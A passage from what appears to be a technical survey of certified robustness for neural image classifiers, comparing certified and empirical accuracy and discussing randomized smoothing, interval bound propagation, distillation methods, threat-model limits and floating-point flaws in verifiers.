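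The two kinds of guarantee differ in what is random. Ordinary smoothing promises that for *every* fixed input,

P(the certificate is false) ≤ α,

where only the noise is random. The input can be rare, strange or chosen by an enemy. A user who is worried about one particular image can also repeat the procedure with new noise and keep the smaller radius. With α = 0.001, that radius is too large with a probability of at most one in a million, because both runs would have to fail.

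A proxy certificate promises that the same probability is at most α when the input is random too. It is an average over future inputs, the choice of calibration images and the noise. Four things follow:

- Failures can be concentrated. With α = 5% and ten equally common classes, half of all the images in one class could receive false approvals while the other nine classes had none.
- New noise may not help. If the proxy is wrong about a certain image because the network is overconfident there, it will probably be wrong every time.
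- The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. If the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, up to 5/56.1 ≈ 8.9% of its approvals could be false.
- The original images must come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who may perturb images is covered, but one who can also choose which images to submit is not. Even without an attacker, an unlucky calibration set can push the rate above 5%.

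The guarantee for RRISE is an average over inputs in the same sense. This may be enough for a service that handles millions of routine images and can tolerate a known failure rate. It is much less useful when a single image matters, or when someone can search for inputs on which the certificate fails.

Averages over inputs can also indicate how a smoothed classifier will perform on new data, which individual certificates do not. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the expected error on new inputs when an attacker may perturb each one within a certified radius. The classifier takes its vote over noisy weights as well as noisy inputs. Both the error bound and the radius depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so training includes a penalty that keeps these norms small.

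## Why certified accuracy is lower than empirical accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ReLU networks have a certified accuracy of about 36%, and SortNet has 40.39%. These scores belong to different networks, and the certified ones may be less robust, so the difference does not necessarily measure the share of images that neither attacks nor verifiers can settle.

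Let T be an adversarially trained network and S a network trained for certificates. If E, R and C stand for empirical, true and certified robust accuracy, then

E(T) − C(S) = [E(T) − R(T)] + [R(T) − R(S)] + [R(S) − C(S)].

- E(T) − R(T) is the share of images on which T has an error that the attacks missed.
- R(T) − R(S) is the real robustness lost by training for provability. It is negative if S is the more robust network.
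- R(S) − C(S) is the share of images on which S is robust but the verifier's bound is too loose or its time runs out.

Researchers can measure E and C but usually not R, so they can only put limits on each term.

### The bounds for the small network

The small network's exact ℓ∞ radius at (0.5, 0) is 0.5, so each method's error is easy to see. The table lists the ℓ∞ results from the earlier sections.

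| Method | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | proves safety below | 0.25 |
| Lipschitz constant | proves safety below | 0.354 |
| CROWN | proves safety below | 0.417 |
| α-CROWN | proves safety below | 0.445 |
| Branch and bound, one split | proves safety below | 0.5 |
| Gradient-sign attack | finds an error at | 0.5 |
| Raising x2 in steps of 0.2 | finds an error at | 0.6 |
| Lowering x1 as much as x2 rises | finds no error | – |

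The first four rows show bounds that are too loose, and the last two show attacks that miss.

The table does not show the loss of real robustness, because every row describes the same network. Removing the second hidden unit, as in the section on certified training, closes the gap between attack and certificate, but only by halving the true radius.

Randomized smoothing is missing from the table because it certifies a smoothed version of the classifier, and does so in the ℓ2 norm rather than ℓ∞. At this input, its ℓ2 radius of 0.538 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.38.

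### Unlike comparisons

Much of the published gap comes from comparing large leaderboard networks, which often train on millions of generated images, with small certified ones. Certified training for the ℓ∞ norm mostly uses a seven-layer convolutional network and the original training images. An adversarially trained network of that design, described below, has 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. If it replaces the leaderboard network in the comparison, the gap to the best ReLU certificate in the same study falls from 39 points to about 6.

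The other 33 points are still relevant, because IBP's bounds tend to loosen with depth and certified training has therefore not been able to use the same large designs. Comparing networks of different designs also inflates the clean-accuracy gaps in *VanillaBench*, but matching networks by year barely changes them.

The two percentages may also be calculated over different sets of inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 points on one data set, but its empirical figure covers only the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while its certified accuracy covers all inputs. If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and withstands the attack on 90% of the inputs it gets right, its empirical accuracy is 90% over those inputs and 72% over all inputs.

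The paper points out this difference but attributes the size of the gap mainly to certifying with only 200 noisy copies. Using so few copies does limit the certified radius substantially. With σ = 0.25 and the usual failure probability of 0.001, 200 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.46, even if every vote agrees, compared with 0.95 for 100,000. But the attack was also weak because it used perturbations computed for a different model, so the empirical accuracy is probably too high.

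### AD-CERT: a robust teacher and a provable student

Melis and colleagues compared adversarial and certified training on the same seven-layer design. Their method, AD-CERT (June 2026), is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network.

1. Train the teacher adversarially, then fix its weights.
2. For each training image, run PGD against the student.
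3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image and the student's on the attacked image.
4. Compute the student's IBP loss over the norm ball.
5. Train the student on (1 − α) · (divergence) + α · (IBP loss).

This is the MTL-IBP loss, except that the attack term uses the teacher's probabilities instead of the label. The weight α is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255.

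Replacing the label with the teacher's probability changes how strongly training increases the margin. Suppose the small network is the student at (0.5, 0), with ε = 0.3, and the teacher gives class A a probability of 73%. The student gives A 60% on the attacked input. With an ordinary label, the slope of the attack loss with respect to A's logit is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, and it stays negative however large the margin becomes, so training keeps increasing the margin. With the teacher's probability, the slope is 0.60 − 0.73 = −0.13, and it reaches zero once the student's margin on the attacked input is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. It may also keep the weights smaller, which would tighten the IBP bounds.

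The teacher's robustness carries over only if the student is trained on attacked images. In a test without the IBP term, a student trained to match the teacher's outputs only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had higher clean accuracy than the teacher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images gave 41.64%. The teacher's robustness matters less with the IBP term included. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one then lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%.

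### CC-DIST and the other rivals

CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced four months earlier in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also uses an adversarially trained teacher. It matches features, the values that enter the last layer, instead of output probabilities. The ideal loss would be the largest squared distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features on any image in the ball. An attack underestimates this distance and IBP overestimates it, so CC-DIST mixes the two estimates.

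For example, suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 0.8, the student's value on the attacked image is 0.6, and IBP gives the student a range from 0.2 to 1.4. Mixing the attacked value and the IBP range with equal weights gives a range from 0.4 to 1.0. The lower end is farther from the teacher's value, at a distance of 0.4, so this feature adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the loss. CC-DIST adds the sum over all features to the loss of CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but mixes margins instead of losses.

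Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by a point, but certified accuracy barely changed.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The first three columns are from Melis and colleagues, who took the MTL-IBP results from CTBENCH. The last column has the highest certified results from Kaulen's later MTL-IBP networks, mentioned in the section on certified training.

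| Test set and ε | MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | MTL-IBP, Kaulen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 83.54 / 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 57.19 / 35.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

AD-CERT beats the ReLU methods that Melis and colleagues compared it with, but the last column shows that better tuning of an older method can gain more than distillation did. AD-CERT stays ahead only at 8/255, by 0.35 points. That lead may be due to chance, because the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three runs was 0.15 points for AD-CERT and 0.90 for MTL-IBP.

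Melis and colleagues also trained CC-DIST with their own code and settings, and AD-CERT certified 5.4 points more than CC-DIST at 2/255. But CC-DIST reached only 59.80% in that test, compared with an average of 64.43% in De Palma's runs. Most of the difference probably comes from the settings, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could reduce it.

### What the teacher's zero means

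This table compares each AD-CERT student with its teacher. "AA" is accuracy under AutoAttack, and all figures are in per cent.

| Test set and ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AA | Student, clean | Student, AA | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
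| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of every teacher as approximately zero, but an image may be robust even if the verifier fails to prove it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%, while the student's is between 35.84% and 36.69%. The figures therefore do not show that certified training raised robust accuracy from zero to 36%.

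The total gap at 8/255 is 41.99 − 35.84 = 6.15 points. The student's verifier accounts for at most 0.85 points of this gap. Certified training lowers real robustness by at most 6.15 points, and could raise it.

Certified training probably lowered this network's true robust accuracy. AutoAttack is usually close to the best attacks on adversarially trained networks, so the teacher's true robust accuracy is likely near 42%, which would put the loss at roughly five or six points. The loss in clean accuracy is certain and much larger, at almost 20 points.

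The comparison also depends on the teacher. With a different training schedule, the teacher had 78.71% accuracy on clean inputs but only 35.93% under AutoAttack. Its student had 35.95% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.21% certified accuracy, so certified training lost at most 0.72 points of robust accuracy in that pair.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student is provably more robust than the teacher. Its certified accuracy of 93.98% is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper limit on the teacher's robust accuracy. The margin is only 0.15 points, but the result holds regardless of how strong the attack was or whether anyone can verify the teacher.

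The certified accuracies of zero are based on little data. Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten test images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and proved none of them robust. If those ten were a random sample, a certified accuracy as high as 26% would still produce ten failures about one time in twenty.

De Palma's tests of similar teachers give much stronger evidence because each covers 500 images, with a limit of 600 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 0.0% of images at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255. But it certified 17.4% on TinyImageNet, so "approximately zero" may be quite wrong there. If the true rate were 17.4%, ten attempts would all fail about 15% of the time.

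Varying α, the weight of the IBP loss, gives more direct evidence of a real trade-off. When Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. Too much weight on the bounds therefore lowers both robustness and certified accuracy, while too little makes the network too hard to verify.

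### Certified training used against attacks

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that the IBP loss can help networks withstand attacks even when certification is not a goal, so tight bounds do not always reduce robustness. It first observed that networks trained on stronger attacks already have smaller IBP losses. On CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD training gave a smaller IBP loss than five-step training, and both gave smaller losses than N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from unusually large random noise. This fits the idea that multi-step training makes a network more nearly linear around each image, which also tightens its bounds.

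The usual way of mixing the losses fails on the deeper networks common in this research, because their IBP losses are enormous. Suppose the attack loss is 1.5 and the IBP loss is a million. A weighted average with 10% on the IBP loss is about 100,000, so the attack loss hardly counts. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses instead:

(attack loss)^(1−α) · (IBP loss)^α.

With α = 0.1 this gives about 5.7. Reducing the IBP loss tenfold lowers the product by about 21%, whatever the loss's starting value. De Palma and colleagues tuned both mixtures for certificates on an 18-layer residual network at 8/255. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy using IBP alone, while MTL-IBP reached almost none.

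When De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for empirical robustness instead, it prevented catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, and in some settings it matched or beat five-step PGD training. With a shallower network and longer training, pure IBP training beat ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10. They also introduced ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss that needs only one evaluation of the network. ForwAbs can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, with much less extra computation.

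These gains hold only for some networks, schedules and radii, so they don't make certified training a general replacement for PGD training. But they show that tightening the bounds can remove real errors as well as make proofs easier. This is most plausible at large radii, because PGD training works poorly there.

### HyCAS

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tries to improve both certified and empirical accuracy with one design, HyCAS. It combines convolutions that cannot magnify distances with random filters and random masks on the features. The network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so a quarter of its margin is a valid certified ℓ2 radius. Smoothing with input noise provides a separate certificate.

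On chest X-rays, HyCAS certified 61.9% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and had 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best competing methods scored 58.4% and 84.5%, respectively. The two HyCAS scores are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, because both the norms and the networks differ. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ∞ ball extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 12, well beyond the certified radius of 0.5. Dhar and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise for the certificates and with adversarial training for the attacks. They plot the two scores together and attribute part of the gap to pessimistic certificates and part to the mismatch of norms, but such a plot can't separate these causes.

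The comparison also makes the certified results look more exceptional than they are. On ImageNet, HyCAS reached a certified accuracy of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 32.7% at radius 1.5. The comparison omits SmoothAdv, from 2019, which reached 56% and 37% at the same radii.

The certification procedure has another problem. It returns the larger of the two radii with the matching label, but the two certificates apply to different classifiers. One is the vote over noisy inputs, and the other is the network's logits averaged over its internal randomness. Suppose both predict "cat", with radii of 0.5 and 0.4. After a perturbation of length 0.48, the vote might still predict "cat" with a radius of 0.02 while the averaged network predicts "dog" with a radius of 0.08. The procedure would then return "dog", although the original certificate guaranteed "cat" up to 0.5. Each certificate is valid if the user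 commits to one classifier in advance, but the larger radius does not cover a system that switches between them.

### Present methods or a limit of principle

No known theorem prevents anyone from certifying the AD-CERT teachers. An exhaustive search would settle every image eventually, so the obstacle is time.

Work by Baader, Mirman and Vechev in 2020 suggests that networks that IBP can certify are flexible enough to classify well. They proved that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and whose IBP ranges are just as close to the function's true ranges. But such a network may be hard to find. Wang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to translate an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse.

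Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then proved a negative result with only three data points. The inputs −2, 0 and 2 have the labels minus, plus and minus, and the sign of the network's output is its answer. The points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier is robust at each of them for every radius below 1. One such classifier is

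f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network's output is positive for all inputs within a distance of 1 from x = 0. But IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r for radius r, so it certifies only radii below 0.5.

Other networks do better, but none can be certified by IBP at every radius below 1. A network that is robust at all those radii must output exactly 0 at −1 and 1, where the answer changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that when two inputs share an output, the range IBP computes for some slightly smaller interval between them also includes that output. The range for this smaller interval therefore includes 0, so IBP can't certify the network at some radius below 1.

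The two theorems are compatible. For any fixed radius below 1, some network has a valid IBP proof at all three points, but no single network works for every such radius. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The theorem concerns radii that approach half the distance between the closest points from different classes. A radius of 8/255 is only about 30% of that half-distance for CIFAR-10 training images, so the theorem explains little of the gap there.

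Their other result applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The data are points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. If there are at least 2/a + 5 points (with 2/a rounded up), no such network has an IBP proof at radius a. For a = 0.3, that means 12 points. A one-hidden-layer network that is actually robust on these points always exists, so requiring an interval proof restricts what these networks can do, though the limit does not apply to deeper networks.

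De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, since distillation does not raise their certified accuracy there and SortNet's is several points higher. If so, the limitation lies in how they compute a function, not in which functions they can compute. A ReLU network can compute the same function as any SortNet, because it can build absolute values, maxima and sorting out of ReLUs. For instance,

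max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so does their maximum, and interval bound propagation (IBP) gives exactly that range for a unit that takes the maximum directly. If the network instead computes the maximum as a + max(b − a, 0), IBP gives a range from 0 to 2, because it treats a and b − a as unrelated.

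## What a certificate assumes and leaves out

Suppose a verifier certifies a network at an input x with radius ε. It has proved that the network gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. Getting from there to "this system is safe from attack at x" takes four further premises:

1. The attacker stays inside the ball, so the altered input lies within ε of x.
2. The network labels x correctly, and nobody altered x beforehand.
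3. Every input in the ball has the same true label as x.
4. The deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed.

A user who relies on a published certified accuracy, rather than a certificate for the specific input, must also assume that results on test images hold for new images.

Testing with attacks relies on most of these premises too. An AutoAttack score covers only the chosen ball, depends on the original label being correct throughout it, and comes from test images with known labels. The fourth premise is less of a problem, because an attack runs a real program and any error it finds is a real error of that program. But the tester has to assume that no better attack exists, while a certificate doesn't need that assumption.

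### Attacks outside the ball

A real attacker needs only a picture that people don't find suspicious, and the change to it doesn't have to be small in any norm. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which sets no fixed limit on the perturbation. It searches for a change that causes a wrong answer, while penalising roughness, shifts in average colour, and differences between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting change mostly lightens and darkens areas smoothly, so it can be far larger than the certified radius and still be hard to notice. One such change made a smoothed ImageNet classifier label a black swan "hook".

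An attacker may also use a different norm from the certificate's. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, for an input with n values, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq changes up to r if q is smaller than p, but only up to r · n^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger.

Rotating a picture can also take it well outside a norm ball, so rotations need their own certificates. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach, which limits the angle of rotation instead of the change in pixel values. A verifier can divide the permitted angles into short intervals, compute the lowest and highest value of each pixel over each interval, and pass these ranges through the network with bound propagation.

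For the small network, such a certificate can guarantee more than the robustness radius does. Rotating the input (0.5, 0) about the origin by an angle θ moves it an ℓ2 distance of sin(θ/2), so the robustness radius of 0.5 covers only angles below 60 degrees. But an error requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and rotating this input never raises x1 + x2 above 0.71. No rotation causes an error, even one that moves the input twice as far as the robustness radius.

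Patches are small areas that an attacker may fill with anything, such as a sticker on a road sign. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can change the image by up to √75 ≈ 8.7 in ℓ2 norm, far beyond any useful norm ball. One way to certify against patches is to classify narrow strips of the image separately and choose the class with the most votes. With 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide and wrapping around at the edge, a patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. It can therefore switch at most eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up, reducing the lead by at most 16. If "cat" has 22 votes and "dog" has five, the lead is 17, so no patch of this size can change the answer, wherever it is and whatever it contains. The drawback is that each vote uses only an eighth of the image.

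Each of these certificates covers only the set of changes the verifier analysed. A proof for rotations does not cover a rotated image with a patch on it unless the verifier analysed rotations and patches together.

### Certificates for altered inputs

A certificate does not show whether the label is right or, as Cullen and colleagues stress, whether an attacker has already altered the input. In the small network, an attacker could change the input (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 2). The network mislabels the altered input, whose ℓ∞ radius of 0.75 is larger than the original's 0.5.

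Ghiasi and colleagues deliberately made images that a smoothed classifier gets wrong but certifies with a large radius. Their attack lowers the average loss for a wrong class over 400 noisy copies of an image, which makes the vote for that class more one-sided. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals, so using a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy prediction would have favored the attacked images. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the attacked images had a smaller mean radius than the originals, 0.64 against 1.04, although they tried only ten of the possible wrong classes.

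Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that gives one fixed class 75% of the votes at every input. With σ = 0.5, every picture, clean or altered, would get a certified radius of about 0.34. They conclude that only a missing certificate gives a user reliable information.

That claim is too strong if there is good reason to believe the attacker is limited to ε. Suppose the attacker made the received input x′ by changing an original x by at most ε, and the system certifies x′ at radius ε. Then x lies inside the certified ball around x′, so the network gives both the same label and the attack has no effect. If a certified answer is wrong, either the attacker went beyond ε or the network was already wrong on the original. But few systems can enforce ε, and the certificate does not show whether the attacker stayed within it.

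Certificates may also help an attacker. If the current point has a certified radius of r, no step shorter than r can change the label, so the attacker can skip all of them. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues present an attack that uses this information. Its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller than that of similar attacks. They therefore want systems to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would not stop an attacker who has the weights and can compute the certificates independently.

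### Balls that contain another class

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any MNIST digit contains the same uniformly grey image, so a network that did not change its label within any such ball would have to give every digit the same label. Researchers have certified networks at a radius of 0.4, which is not much smaller.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether people still see the same digit throughout these balls. Their program takes a test digit, finds a similar training image of another class, shifts and rotates that image to match, and then makes the test digit look more like it while staying within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered randomly chosen digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at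 least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

| ℓ∞ radius | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers gave the altered images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images from the program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, since the network kept its answers, but people no longer thought those answers were right.

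The researchers designed these images to cause disagreement, so the results don't estimate accuracy on ordinary digits. They do show that 0.4 is too large a radius for MNIST. If a person can turn most digits into other digits within that distance, a network certified at 0.4 must misclassify at least one image in most of its certified balls. At the standard radius of 0.3, this is true of roughly a quarter of the balls.

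Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. Robust training made it worse. Among the images at radius 0.3 that people relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 33% and a PGD-trained network on none. Those percentages come from only about 20 images, but agreement with people also fell across a series of networks trained at increasing radii.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, and a simplified version of their theoretical example shows why. Suppose the feature x1 is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. Another feature, x2, is 1 or −1 and happens to match the label in 95% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only x2 has 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, although changing x1 by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label. MNIST has such features. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good and very robust sign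 of an "8" in that data set, but not in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the robust networks' reliance on such features, but they still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

A better measure of distance would help if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because with it, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example.

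For colour photographs, the usual radii are probably small enough in most cases that a change within them doesn't alter what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues collect examples that involve larger changes, such as an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. They also used an ℓ2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while certified ℓ2 radii on ImageNet are mostly below 3. Small objects are the exception, since a much smaller change can cover them up.

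### Rounding errors in verified networks

Most proofs of robustness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps about seven significant digits, and double precision keeps about 16. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives 2020.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these errors into attacks on MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming:

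1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of about 10^−7 to that image until the real program misclassifies it.

They tried 32 images from each of two data sets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. All these failures needed an image at the edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since it certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

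This slack does not protect against someone who can choose the weights. Suppose the small network adds 20 million to h1 and h2 and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the output is unchanged, and the network is robust at (0.5, 0) for ε = 0.48. But near 20 million, single precision can store only even whole numbers. At (0.6, 0.48), h1 = 1.08 becomes 2 and h2 = 0.12 becomes 0, so the margin is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 instead of 0.04.

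Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did something similar to real networks. The certifier in these tests used exact arithmetic and had been formally proved correct, but the proof assumed that the network used exact arithmetic too. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within that radius that the network put in another class. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

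Using the same search on the unmodified networks, Murray found no false certificates at the usual radii, only at radii of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained network but a serious one when the developer has a reason to cheat.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used large numbers to hide a whole class from the verifier MIPVerify. One unit in their network adds a very large number, subtracts it, and adds 1. The deployed program did this in an order that kept the 1, but the verifier's solver used an order that lost it. As a result, MIPVerify reported that the network gave every possible input the same label, with each of three solvers and at every setting they tried. They used the same method to build a backdoor into a digit classifier, triggered when the top left pixel is brighter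 than 0.05. Adding tiny perturbations to the weights stops this attack, but they expect other attacks to be possible.

### Repairs for verifiers

Jia and Rinard point out that certifying a slightly larger ε than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding error, because an attacker can scale up the error. A sound method has to bound it. Some verifiers do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which works if the bounds also cover the way the deployed program calculates. A faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the proof. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding the output removes any numerical error.

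Murray's repair keeps the usual Lipschitz certificate and adds a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. No Lipschitz constant could account for rounding, since two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different values. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and takes only milliseconds per input. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the program that applies it.

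Analysing the network's actual code would be more direct, but general software verifiers can't yet do this at a useful scale. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool ESBMC correctly settled 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Even the verification competition can only fix one version of the reference software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts are then reproducible but still depend on the implementation.

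### Rounding errors in randomized smoothing

Smoothing has a different weakness, because its proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show that rounding can destroy this overlap. Their example has a single input value and this base classifier:

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255.

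In exact arithmetic, F is always 1. On a computer, a plus noise passes the test almost every time, but 0 plus noise passes only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of at least 1.26 around a. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 from a. New samples would give the same false certificate, so the error does not come from the small failure probability that sampling allows.

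The effect is larger for images because every pixel offers a separate clue to the original. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two classes, that has 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could pass an official robustness test by adding such a classifier to an ordinary network.

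The repair is to round each noisy image to whole brightness steps before the network receives it. Each pixel then has finitely many possible values, so a program can compute their probabilities to high precision and sample from them using random integers. This also avoids relying on the computer's imperfect generator of normal noise. On CIFAR-10, the repaired method took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the same noise was reused for all images, and certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These small differences are a good reason to use the sound version for images. The similar accuracies also suggest that ordinary networks do not accidentally benefit from rounding errors.

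### From test images to new inputs

A certified accuracy of 40% is measured on a test set and does not guarantee that any particular new picture is safe. Mangal and colleagues distinguish certifying a test set, which estimates how well a network will do, from certifying at run time, which checks each input as it arrives.

Certificates give a lower bound on a network's average accuracy under attack. Let V be the probability that the network is both correct and certified at radius ε on a new, unaltered input. If inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and the true label is constant within ε of each input, then accuracy under any attack limited to ε is at least V. This is because whenever the unaltered input is correct and certified, the network gives the altered input the same label, and by assumption that label is still right. The certified accuracy measured on a test set is only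 an estimate of V. With 10,000 test images and a result of 40%, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. If the new inputs come from a different source, such as another camera, the estimate may be far off.

A run-time certificate does not depend on where the input came from, but it does not show that the label is right. The system can reject uncertified inputs or pass them to a person. An attacker can then cause a rejection with a harmless change, as with abstentions in smoothing. In the small network, the Lipschitz certificate at (0.5, 0) has an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. If the system requires a radius of 0.3, an attacker can raise x2 by 0.3. The label is still right, but the margin falls to 0.4 and the certified radius to 0.2, so the system rejects the input. If the system requires a radius of ε, this certificate would need a radius above 2ε at the original input to guarantee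 acceptance after any change of up to ε.

Speed also matters more at run time. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of cases for a small, adversarially trained network. They therefore see certification as useful mainly for networks trained so that they can be certified quickly.

### Whether norm-ball certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues accept that the norm-ball attacker is unrealistic, since real attackers can make larger changes but often cannot control every pixel. They defend the threat model as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on meaningless changes is relying on the wrong features. They also argue that the tools carry over to other threats, as with the certificate for angles, and that robust networks tend to be easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks.

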